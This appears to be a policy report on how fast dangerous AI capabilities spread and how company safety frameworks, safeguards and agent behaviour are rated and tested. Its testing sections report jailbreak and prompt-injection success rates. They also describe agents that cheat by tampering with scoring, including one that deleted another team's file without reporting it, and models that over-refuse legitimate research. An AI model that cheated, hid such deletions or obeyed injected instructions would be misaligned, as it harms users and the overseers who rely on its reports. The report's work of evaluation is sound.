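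Reliability matters less to an attacker who can afford many attempts. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking the simulated network. Moonshot later released K3's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Even a start-up with no training budget could now have a model that has completed this attack.

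The simulated network is easier to attack than a well-defended real one, since it has no staff trying to stop the intruder and no penalty for setting off alarms. Epoch AI has since tested a follower's model, GLM-5.3, on real software. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to work out the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. Many people use Firefox, but these attacks don't show that the model could attack a power grid.

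### What slows the spread

Lack of computing power is the main obstacle for companies behind the leaders. A company that can afford one large training run may not be able to afford the experiments that make the run worthwhile, or the chips to serve many customers afterwards. American companies are building data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars, while export controls restrict Chinese companies' access to advanced chips and China's own chip industry is behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said it may be widening.

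Chip controls have limits, because companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. The controls also do more to keep followers behind the leaders than to keep any particular capability from them. If followers stay six months behind, they never catch up, but they still get each dangerous capability six months after the leaders do.

Leaders can make distillation harder by keeping their strongest models private or limiting them to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. They may also pull further ahead by using their best models to speed up research. Epoch AI considered this effect small in April 2026 but expected it to grow within a few years.

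How fast capabilities spread also depends on whether followers keep publishing their weights. If Moonshot or Zhipu stopped, other companies could no longer get the abilities of their new models directly. Epoch AI saw signs that Alibaba was moving towards closed releases, but Baidu moved the other way and opened its models after DeepSeek's success with R1.

Public benchmarks overstate how far capabilities have spread, because followers tend to do better on them than on tests they haven't seen. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish. Yet the joint test by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found K3 significantly below the most recent leading models, both at building attacks on software flaws and on the simulated network. *How far behind are open models?* found that public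 benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. That correction would raise Epoch AI's general estimate from four months to nearly eight.

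## How good are the frameworks and safety systems companies have today?

Even the best frameworks are incomplete, and the safety systems vary far more than the frameworks suggest. In the most detailed study of frameworks, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%. In tests, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic resist misuse and avoid cheating much better than most rivals, though none does so every time.

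Framework ratings show what companies have promised, disclosure counts show what they have told the public, and tests show how their models behave. A high score on one can't substitute for evidence from the others.

### Scoring the documents

In its December 2025 study, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the non-profit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Each company got a percentage on each criterion, and SaferAI combined these into a weighted total. It published a supporting quotation and its reasoning for each of the 780 scores, so a company that disagrees with a score can see what to dispute.

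The totals ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%. SaferAI also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria would score 54%, three times the median. For having an executive in charge of risk, for example, that company would get Anthropic's score of 75%, while the median company scored zero.

| Area | What it covers | Median | Best of the twelve on every criterion |
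|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Who decides, who checks them, what the company publishes | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards, and monitoring of whether they work | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | Finding risks and working out how they could cause harm | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | How much risk is acceptable, and which thresholds follow from that | 17% | 39% |

Governance has the most room for quick improvement. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, even though a company can copy an audit committee from a bank or a competitor without doing any new research. Risk analysis is harder to improve quickly, because a company that copied every competitor's best ideas would still score only 39%.

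The companies were consistently weak in three areas. Most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Their safeguards against loss of control were mostly research plans. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. A company could say, for instance, that it will accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills 1,000 people. Outsiders could then argue about the figure and would notice if the company relaxed it. Without a figure, a company in effect decides what risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards.

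SaferAI scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and a company may do more or less than it writes down, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it has dealt with a third of the risk. The standard comes from a proposal whose lead author also worked on the study, and meeting it would require a young industry to provide the kind of assurance that aviation took decades to develop. That difficulty is a weak objection to the 54%, though, because at least one AI company had already adopted each practice behind that figure.

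Some of the scores are out of date, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index uses newer documents and a wider range of evidence, collected up to 3 June. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, which range from bug bounties to whistleblower policies. Seven reviewers graded each company in six domains and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades on the American university scale, where an A is 4, a B is 3 and a C is 2.

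| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B- | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 (D-) | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D-) | D- | F | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D | D- | F | D |
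| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | D- |

The table omits two domains, governance and existential safety. Anthropic got the best grade for governance, a B. No company got higher than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping very advanced AI under control.

The framework grades closely follow the overall ranking, except for xAI's. Its published framework had numerical limits, which sounds like what SaferAI wanted, but it got only a D. The reviewers complained that no procedure connected those limits to decisions about releasing a model. Limits do little good if the company doesn't have to act when a model crosses them.

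Z.ai and Alibaba got a D- for their frameworks even though neither had published one. The institute says their grades largely reflect Chinese regulation. It says the same about DeepSeek, which got an F, so the reviewers must have seen other differences or given credit for the regulation unevenly. DeepSeek's December policy came too late to affect its grade.

Besides the weakened promises to pause, the reviewers' most common complaint about the leading companies was that nobody could measure their thresholds. They made some version of this complaint about Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They also wanted OpenAI to stop letting its leadership overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and to assess the risks of using a model internally before its staff adopt it widely.

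The index and the SaferAI study both rank Anthropic first, but the two results are not fully independent. The four indicators in the institute's framework domain have the same names as SaferAI's four areas, so both groups assessed much the same things. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven reviewers agreed on Anthropic's 2.66 or whether it averages very different grades.

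### Counting what companies disclose

The most concrete figure on disclosure still comes from SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 31 of 857 Chinese models. The nine companies in the count released about 95 models each on average, so the count must include many small models and minor variants. A company that reported tests for its main model but not for a dozen smaller versions would look very secretive, so the count probably understates how often these companies report on the models that matter most.

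The timing is harder to excuse, because the safety results for 22 of the 31 models came out after launch. If an open-weight model gets a bad result after launch, the developer can't recall the copies people have already downloaded.

Without an American figure, the count can't show that Chinese companies disclose less than American ones. In the index, which allows a rough comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got much better grades for information sharing than any Chinese company, but xAI got the same D as Z.ai and Alibaba, and Mistral did no better than DeepSeek. However, these grades cover more than safety results. One of the ten indicators is whether a company endorsed a public statement on superintelligence in October 2025, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey.

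Gray Swan (2026), a security company that tests models for AI developers, points out that even the leading companies keep much of the data from their internal safety tests private. On 1 December, Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own results.

### Testing safeguards against misuse

Outsiders can test a model's safeguards by attacking it, however little its developer has disclosed. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300.

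All four developers had frameworks that covered weapons and cyberattacks, yet an amateur could afford to get past the safeguards on two of their models. FAR.AI proposed a minimum standard made up entirely of defences that other developers already use, so Google and xAI could meet it without inventing anything.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* has newer results. It covers 17 benchmarks and 78 models, though not every model is tested on every benchmark. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. Against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of attempts succeeded for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released a day later in November, the rates were 5.7% and 6.2%.

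These rates are low for a single attempt. But if attempts were independent, someone who made ten attempts on biological weapons would have about a 25% chance of jailbreaking Astra at least once, and about a 47% chance of jailbreaking Neon. Building a working weapon would still take much more than a successful jailbreak in a test.

Gray Swan runs public competitions too, in which people attack models without knowing which ones they are. In the November round, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and succeeded 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, where 0.3% of attempts worked, and the easiest was Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, where 11.4% did. At those rates, an attacker would need about 230 independent attempts for an even chance of breaking Terra, and six for Nemotron.

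### Testing how agents behave

A model that refuses every request for a weapon can still be a dangerous agent. Gray Swan's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often an agent cheats on an ordinary task. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

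OpenAI's agents showed the same tendency when they attacked Hugging Face. The rates in the table come from the tracker and from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
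| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

With only 25 scenarios, the gap between 0.8% and 1.1% means little, but the gap between 4.1% and 50.9% is far too large to be chance. Google's results vary almost as widely as those in the whole table, and the newer Gemini 4 models did much better than Gemini 3.8 Flash. A customer who chose a model by its maker's reputation could get an agent that cheats in one run in twelve or one that cheats in nearly two out of three.

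Even GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate of cheating, would cheat 8,000 times a day if customers ran a million tasks a day with it and it cheated as often as in the test. The real rate could be lower, since many everyday tasks offer no easy way to cheat, or higher, if the model recognises tests and behaves better in them.

Agents can also follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in something they read, such as a web page or an email. This is called indirect prompt injection. An agent summarising a customer's inbox, for example, might obey a message telling it to forward everything to a stranger. Fakti.bg reports that these attacks succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

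Google has one of the worst results for cheating and two very good ones for prompt injection. Moonshot's data filtering may make Kimi K3.1 Pro less useful to a hacker who controls it, but it didn't stop attackers from taking over the model.

### Comparing open and closed models

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models did worst on Gray Swan's tracker. The prompt-injection figures and the November competition support that, but the cheating figures don't, because Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did poorly on cheating and both are closed. Keeping the weights private lets a company put filters around a model, but it doesn't make the model do its work honestly.

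Filters also complicate comparisons of how models respond to harmful requests. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, has a safety index that tests closed models through their makers' own services but runs open-weight models on the firm's own machines, without safety classifiers (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). Suppose two models each refuse 80% of harmful requests, and the maker of the closed one has a classifier that catches three-quarters of the rest. The closed model would stop 95% of harmful requests and the open one 80%, even though their developers had trained them equally well.

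Artificial Analysis chose this set-up to simulate how a motivated attacker would use each model. It is fair for that purpose, because an attacker who downloads a model has no reason to install a filter. It is less fair to a hospital or bank that runs an open model behind its own good filters. It may also overstate how safe open models are, since attackers can train them to stop refusing.

The index combines five sets of tests and rewards models both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on similar subjects, because otherwise a model that refused everything would come first. Refusals carry more weight. If they counted twice as much as answers in a weighted average, a model that refused 95% of harmful requests but answered only 60% of harmless ones would score 83%, while one that refused 85% and answered 95% would score 88%. Whether the second model is safer depends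 on what is in the extra 10% of harmful requests that it doesn't refuse.

The first version covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out cases that call for judgement, such as manipulation, or depend heavily on context, such as privacy.

### How far to trust the tests

Refusal is a crude measure of safety. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* tested 16 combinations of models and tools on 61 legitimate research tasks and 46 that looked like real research but concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate tasks and from 1% to 62% on the dangerous ones. Many combinations refused legitimate tasks at least as often as dangerous ones, apparently because of the tasks' subject matter rather than the danger they posed. A test with only harmful requests would have made these combinations look cautious.

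Scores also go out of date quickly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found that models' results could change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep adjusting the safeguards around their models. A test result therefore may not describe the service that customers get a month later.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how much stronger they should become as models improve. Evaluators also use different measures, which nobody can convert into one another: FAR.AI measures the cost of an attack, Gray Swan the success rate per attempt, and Artificial Analysis a balance of refusals and answers.

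The testers also have commercial ties to the industry. Gray Swan does private work for AI developers, and it created 12 of its 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps editorial control and publishes a conflict-of-interest policy. The poor results for Nvidia's own model are some reassurance of its independence. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training on them but makes the tests harder for outsiders to check. Nvidia also helped Artificial Analysis draw up its list of risks, with support from Gray Swan and others, so the two projects are not entirely separate.

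The biggest limitation is that all of these tests cover only models or the filters around them. None checks whether a company's sandboxes hold, whether anyone acts on an alert at night, or how well the company protects its weights. The worst known failures of 2026 were of this kind. OpenAI could have had the best score on every public benchmark in July and still missed the warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

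### Do the objections to the indexes hold up?

A common objection is that indexes reward publication, so a company that tests carefully but publishes nothing can look the same as one that doesn't test at all. The Future of Life Institute's results are consistent with this, since the five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. But if we remove the information-sharing grades and average the other five domains equally, only Z.ai and Alibaba swap places, and they were practically tied. This only partly answers the objection, because the reviewers relied on public documents in the other domains too.

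The model tests are a better answer to the objection that the index grades reflect how much companies publish. Anthropic and OpenAI are at the top of the index and did well in the tests, while xAI is near the bottom and did badly, and publication can't explain that pattern. The objection is stronger for Google. Its overall grade is close to OpenAI's, but its models' test results range from very good to very bad, so the grade is a poor guide to any one model.

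Chinese companies are subject to different rules, which don't require a framework. This explains some of the missing documents, and the reviewers took it into account. It doesn't explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's result on prompt injection, which is as dangerous to customers in China as in the United States. But the result is poor evidence about Chinese models in general, because it comes from one company's model and an American model did worse.

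Mistral says that the index does not suit open models. This is a fair criticism of some indicators. For example, one measures how well a company protects its safeguards from further training, which is very hard to do once anyone can download the weights. But Z.ai and Alibaba release weights too, and they got a C- for current harms while Mistral got an F. A company can also identify risks, set thresholds and say who makes decisions without keeping its weights closed.

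The tests further weaken Mistral's case, because if attackers can more easily misuse or take over open models, developers have more reason to assess those models carefully before release. The figures for Kimi and Nemotron don't show how Mistral's own models would do. But the institute's reviewers had evidence about Mistral's models, and one of their three recommendations was that the company improve its weak results on safety benchmarks.

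## What can a smaller or later company put in place?

A company well behind the leaders can start with a few cheap tests and put off the expensive evaluations and safeguards until a model's scores show they are needed. It can copy most of the paperwork and some of the tools. Secure facilities and a manager willing to cancel a launch are harder to get, and a company that waits for a worrying score before looking for them will probably be too late.

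### A framework in two stages

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a draft policy for pre-frontier developers, meaning companies whose models are still clearly less capable than the leading ones. In the first stage, the company runs low-cost benchmarks during development and before each release. It stays in this stage as long as its most advanced model meets three conditions:

- The model scores below every limit in the "general capability threshold", a set of benchmarks for general knowledge, maths and programming.
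- It scores below every limit in the "pre-hazard thresholds", which cover skills related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research.
- The company has not specially trained it on chemical or biological data.

If any score exceeds its limit, the company moves to the second stage, with full evaluations and matching safeguards. The reasoning is that a model that does badly on questions about laboratory procedures is very unlikely to be able to guide someone through making a weapon. A good score is only a reason to test the model further and doesn't show that it is dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) notes that evaluations vary a lot in the resources they take and the strength of the evidence they give. METR's design uses evaluations that take few resources but give weak evidence to decide when to run the more demanding ones that give strong evidence.

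Benchmark scores can be misleadingly high or low. If the model saw the questions in training, its score will be too high, and the company may pay for evaluations it didn't need. Careless testing is worse because it makes the score too low. For example, the draft lists a score of 57.4% for GPT-4o on ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory protocols, but the testers got that figure by asking each question 32 times and taking the most common answer. A company that asks each question once and compares its result with 57.4% will make its own model look weaker than it is.

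### Who should reset the baseline?

METR sets the general threshold below the frontier of early 2024, but gives that date as an example and leaves the actual limits blank. The date is now too old to be much use. GPT-4o scored 76.6% on the maths benchmark MATH, while the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 94.3% on a sample of the same problems. A newcomer that trained on a stronger model's answers would probably cross the threshold with its first model, so the less demanding stage would not reduce its work.

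The obvious fix, keeping the baseline a fixed time behind the frontier (two years, for example), has the same flaw as a relative compute threshold, because the baseline would keep rising even past dangerous levels. By August 2025, the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had all taken precautions because their models might be able to help novices make biological weapons. METR's later template, based on the EU code, presumes that any model with similar scores on biology tests has reached a dangerous level. With a two-year lag, a company could match those three models in late 2027 and still count as pre-frontier.

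The baseline should therefore stay a margin for error below the performance of the strongest models that evaluators have tested and found not to be dangerous. For biology, that limits it to a narrow range between the models of early 2024 and those of spring 2025. Human experts are a steadier reference, since their score on ProtocolQA (79%) doesn't change when new models come out.

Under the draft, the company resets its own limits. A committee approves each change at least two weeks before it takes effect, and the company publishes the change. This is quick, but the company benefits from a higher limit. The industry could instead reset limits jointly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the "baselining challenge" as an open question that may benefit from shared practice. The Forum's members have the most data, but they would be setting rules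 for their future competitors.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have the government define AI hazard levels and the safeguards for each, much as it already does for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would write these and have six months to publish them. These agencies have knowledge about weapons that no start-up should have, but a list of benchmarks goes out of date faster than most agencies revise their rules.

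The government testing institutes, AISI and CAISI, seem best placed for now to publish fresh reference scores once or twice a year. They already test models from many developers and have no product to sell. Until somebody publishes these scores, a company could at least require its outside auditor's approval before raising its limits.

### A hypothetical company

Suppose a company with 120 employees trains its first large model, using 3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below the compute thresholds in all of the laws, so the company adopts METR's draft voluntarily. It hasn't reset the baseline, and it sets its limits somewhat below METR's reference scores. The limits and the model's scores in this table are invented.

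| Test | Subject | Reference scores | Company's limit | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | GPT-4o 85.7% | 83% | 80% |
| MATH | Maths | GPT-4o 76.6% | 72% | 68% |
| ProtocolQA | Laboratory protocols | Human expert 79%, GPT-4o 57.4% | 50% | **54%** |
| BioLP-bench | Laboratory protocols | Human expert 38.4%, GPT-4o 20% | 15% | 12% |
| eyeballvul | Finding software flaws | Claude 3 Opus 14.1% | 10% | 7% |
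| LiveCodeBench | Programming | Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48.8% | 40% | 35% |

The model passes five of the six tests, but its ProtocolQA score immediately moves the company to the second stage. Whoever runs the tests has to report this to the chief executive, the outside auditor and the rest of the staff.

The company could have predicted this. METR's draft has developers use smaller models to forecast when a larger one will cross a limit. Suppose test versions with 1/100 and 1/10 of the final compute had scored 30% and 42%. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 12 points, the model would reach 50% with about 46% of the final compute. Abilities don't always improve this smoothly, but even a rough forecast would have given the company time to hire.

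The next step is the full evaluation. The company identifies tasks that somebody making a weapon would have to do, and tries to show that the model can't do them even after a serious effort to get it to, including fine-tuning it on harmful tasks. The company can also point to a published evaluation of another model with similar general abilities, which might save a small company much of the work. For biology, METR suggests giving non-experts safe laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without.

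If 9 of 20 people succeed with the model and 6 of 20 succeed without it, the groups are so small that the model's true effect could plausibly be anything from a 15-point reduction in the success rate to a 45-point increase. These results don't show that the model is dangerous, but they don't rule it out either, and the draft requires the company to act unless it can rule out the danger.

The company then has four weeks from the start of the evaluation to confirm that its security is good enough to stop most criminal groups and insiders from stealing the weights. If it can't, it halts further frontier development until it can. Before release, it needs safeguards strong enough to stop the model from giving meaningful help with a weapon. An outside organisation has to approve any plan to train a more capable model. The company repeats the evaluation every six months and whenever effective compute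 (compute adjusted for better methods) has grown fourfold.

METR's draft doesn't estimate how much any of this costs or how many staff it takes. The figures below come mostly from much larger companies.

| What the company needs | How to get it | Known figures |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluations | Buy from specialists, with a small team inside the company | Apollo's work at OpenAI takes six people four months, or two person-years |
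| A classifier for requests and answers | Build from published designs | Anthropic's cheapest design adds about 1% to running costs, not counting development |
| Monitoring and someone to act on alerts | Build and hire | OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the models it covers |
| Protection for the weights | Build, hire and partly rent | RAND's attacker at this level has ten people and up to $1 million |
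| An outside reviewer | Hire | No fee in METR's draft |

Staff are likely to be a large part of the cost. Having someone on duty at all times to handle alerts takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before holidays and illness. If the company needs ten extra people at $250,000 a year each, they will cost $2.5 million a year. Training the model took about 1.7 million chip-hours at the rate assumed earlier for an H100, or $3.3 million if the company rents chips for $2 an hour. A year of the safety team would therefore cost about three-quarters as much as the training run. For a company training a model with 10^26 FLOP, the same team would cost about 2% as much as the run, so a newcomer has more to gain from sharing tools than a leader does.

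### Templates, scales and outside testers

A company can most easily reuse the text of a framework. METR put its longer template, based on the EU code, in the public domain. The November 2025 revision adds California's SB 53 and marks which passages come from which set of rules, so a company can see which ones it would have to keep if it sold in only one place. METR doesn't consider the template state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to an acceptable level. According to METR's *Published company policies*, both drafts are only illustrative, but METR is willing to talk to developers who are writing their own.

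The longer template also explains how a company can use the EU code's exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. The company picks a reference model that was on the market before 10 July 2025 or has been through the full EU process. Its own model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests and create no new ways to cause harm. The company must also know the reference model well, which in METR's version means having built it or having its weights and training details. First-time developers have no earlier model to use, and open-weight developers often publish the weights without the training details, so the exemption will usually help more with a company's second model than with its first.

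Frontier Model Forum reports describe how the largest companies do this work. One report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), acknowledges that setting thresholds for cyberattacks and testing models against them can be challenging even for these companies. A newcomer can save months of work by borrowing the reports' threat models, but it will have to adapt methods designed for a large staff.

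In November 2026, the Forum released version 1.0 of its newest tool, a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software flaws. Business Standard lists the scale's four factors: what ability the jailbreak unlocks, how broad or powerful that ability is, how easily someone can use the jailbreak, and how easily others can find it.

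A small team with ten reported jailbreaks and time to fix only two could use such a scale to decide which to fix. One jailbreak might be a paragraph that anyone can copy from an online forum, but it might only get the model to explain an old, patched flaw. Another might take an expert a week to set up, but then get the model to write working attacks on new flaws. Counting successful jailbreaks would give both the same weight. The scale covers only cyber safeguards so far, and the Forum is taking comments until 21 December. Anthropic has published an early draft of its own severity scale and a detailed list of what Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers are and aren't meant to block. A newcomer could adapt that list.

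Companies can share some classifiers. A classifier that reads only requests and answers can work with any company's model, but a probe like Anthropic's depends on one model's internal activity, so each developer has to train its own. Sharing also carries a risk, because a jailbreak that works against a shared classifier would weaken the safeguards of every company that relies on it.

For testing, a company can hire an evaluator such as Gray Swan, which also lets anyone reuse its public results if they credit it. It can also use free tools. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks into the EU code's four main risks, and its code is public. The pipeline rewords each item in several ways and also puts it into a simulated work setting, because a model may have memorised the original.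 The 18 models tested scored 14 to 37 points lower when only their worst response to each item was counted, so a company that reports only its average score could miss a serious weakness.

The dashboard can also take a model's general ability into account. It combines a safety score *s* with a capability score *c*, both out of 100, using a weight *w* that the user chooses:

score = *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*

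With a weight of 0.5, a small company's model with a safety score of 50 and a capability score of 15 gets √(50 × 85), or about 65. A leading model with a safety score of 75 and a capability score of 55 gets √(75 × 45), or about 58, even though it behaves much better. The weaker model scores higher because it can do less damage when it misbehaves. That is a sensible way to look at risk, but the small company will lose this advantage as its models become more capable, unless their behaviour also improves.

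Emmerson and colleagues warn that their scores don't measure legal compliance or all of the risk. xAI came third of nine companies on the dashboard, although FAR.AI had cheaply broken the safeguards on its Grok 4.5 model. Rewording a question is a much milder test than a determined attack, so a company that runs the free pipeline still needs somebody to try to break its model.

### What a company can't buy in a hurry

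Money can speed up some of this work only so much. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the strongest safeguards FAR.AI tested took more than a year of steady investment. Later companies can build similar safeguards faster because others have already found out what works, but they still have to fit each defence to their own model and test the combination.

Secure facilities also take time. A company that rents chips gets the cloud provider's locks and guards, but it still has to decide which employees can reach the weights and isolate its agents during tests. Restricting access after everyone has had it for a year means rebuilding the tools researchers use every day. METR's four-week limit is realistic only for a company that had most of its security in place before the test.

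The hardest thing to put in place is someone who can refuse a launch. METR's draft has blanks for a responsible person, a committee and an outside reviewer, and these are easy to fill in. But if a company has six months of cash, its investors expect a launch in two months, and the safeguards need another five, anyone who refuses the launch puts everyone's job at risk, including their own. A consultant can recommend a delay but can't keep the company solvent while it waits.

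The founders can take steps early that make it easier to refuse a release later. They can raise enough money to cover a delay, tell investors in advance what would cause one, and give the outside reviewer a contractual veto over release. The draft's anonymous channel for reporting breaches costs very little. These measures don't guarantee that the company will stop, but they are far easier to agree to when the launch is a year away.

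### If the company releases its weights

When a company releases a model's weights, the filters, account checks and monitoring on its servers don't cover copies that people run elsewhere. This is a serious loss because, according to the Frontier Model Forum, developers currently rely more on measures applied after deployment than on experimental ways of removing knowledge from the model. The Forum's explanation is that developers can implement and assess the post-deployment measures more reliably.

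Whatever the company has trained into the model is still there when other people host it. This matters to honest users, many of whom will run the model without any filters. Zico Kolter, the co-founder of Gray Swan, said of people who host such a model themselves, "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in" (as Whitehead reports). Good training can make the model refuse dangerous requests and resist instructions hidden in a web page. It protects much less against someone who wants to misuse the model and can train the refusals away.

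Filtering training data should give longer-lasting protection, because an attacker who wants to restore the missing knowledge has to find the material and teach it to the model. METR's longer template recommends filtering out hazardous chemical and biological data. It cites *Deep Ignorance*, a paper whose full title says that filtering builds "tamper-resistant safeguards" into open-weight models. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that people can get around filtering by adding the knowledge back through fine-tuning or by including it in a prompt. Someone with the right textbook could do the second without training the model.

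How long the protection lasts will therefore depend on the subject and on how much of the missing material an attacker can find. Moonshot's figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro don't measure this, because they compare the model with and without its safety measures, not before and after an outsider retrains it. A company can measure it before release by giving a trusted team the weights and some of the removed material, then recording how much data and computing power the team needs to restore the ability. If the team can do it in an afternoon on one rented chip, the filtering provides very little protection. METR's pre-frontier draft already calls for testers to try what a malicious person with the full weights might try. An attacker would have to steal the weights of a hosted model, but any customer of an open model already has them.

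The company could also release a narrower model. The Frontier Model Forum describes distilling specialised versions from a general model, such as one that is good at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge to help with biological weapons. It is unclear how well this stops people from restoring the missing abilities, and the company would have to maintain several models.

Under METR's longer template, a company keeps a model's weights private if the model could significantly help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. The rule for cyberattacks doesn't mention open weights but has nearly the same effect. It requires the company to check the identity of anyone who uses the model's advanced hacking abilities, which isn't possible if people can download the model and run it themselves.

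The hypothetical company couldn't rule out that its model would help with a weapon. It should offer the model through its own servers, behind a classifier, and keep the weights private until a larger trial shows more clearly whether the model would help. It will lose some users and some goodwill among open-source developers by waiting, but it can't take the weights back once they are published, and it can still publish them next year.

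## Why improve safety systems now rather than later?

A company may need longer to build a good safety system than to acquire a model that requires one. That is the main reason to start now. The full argument has five steps:

1. AI models already have some dangerous capabilities and may soon have others.
2. Companies behind the leaders acquire these capabilities within months or a few years.
3. A company that starts from nothing needs longer than that to build adequate safeguards.
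4. Newcomers and lawmakers copy what the leading companies do.
5. Work on safety systems today will therefore make many later companies' models safer.

The argument is strongest for hacking and weaker for biological weapons. It depends heavily on the claim about how long safeguards take to build, which is true of some safeguards but not others.

### Which dangers are already here?

Hacking is the clearest reason to improve safety systems now. OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical threshold in September 2026, and open-weight models trail the leaders by only about four to seven months. Models succeeded at about 50% of apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2025, up from less than 9% in 2023, according to the UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). The AI Security Institute has since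 found that the length of the hacking tasks models can complete on their own doubles every few months, and that the doubling has sped up.

The evidence on weapons is less direct. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) notes that recent models had crossed developers' thresholds for CBRN weapons, which triggered stronger protections. But in several cases the developer acted because it could not rule out the danger. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly follower companies catch up in biology.

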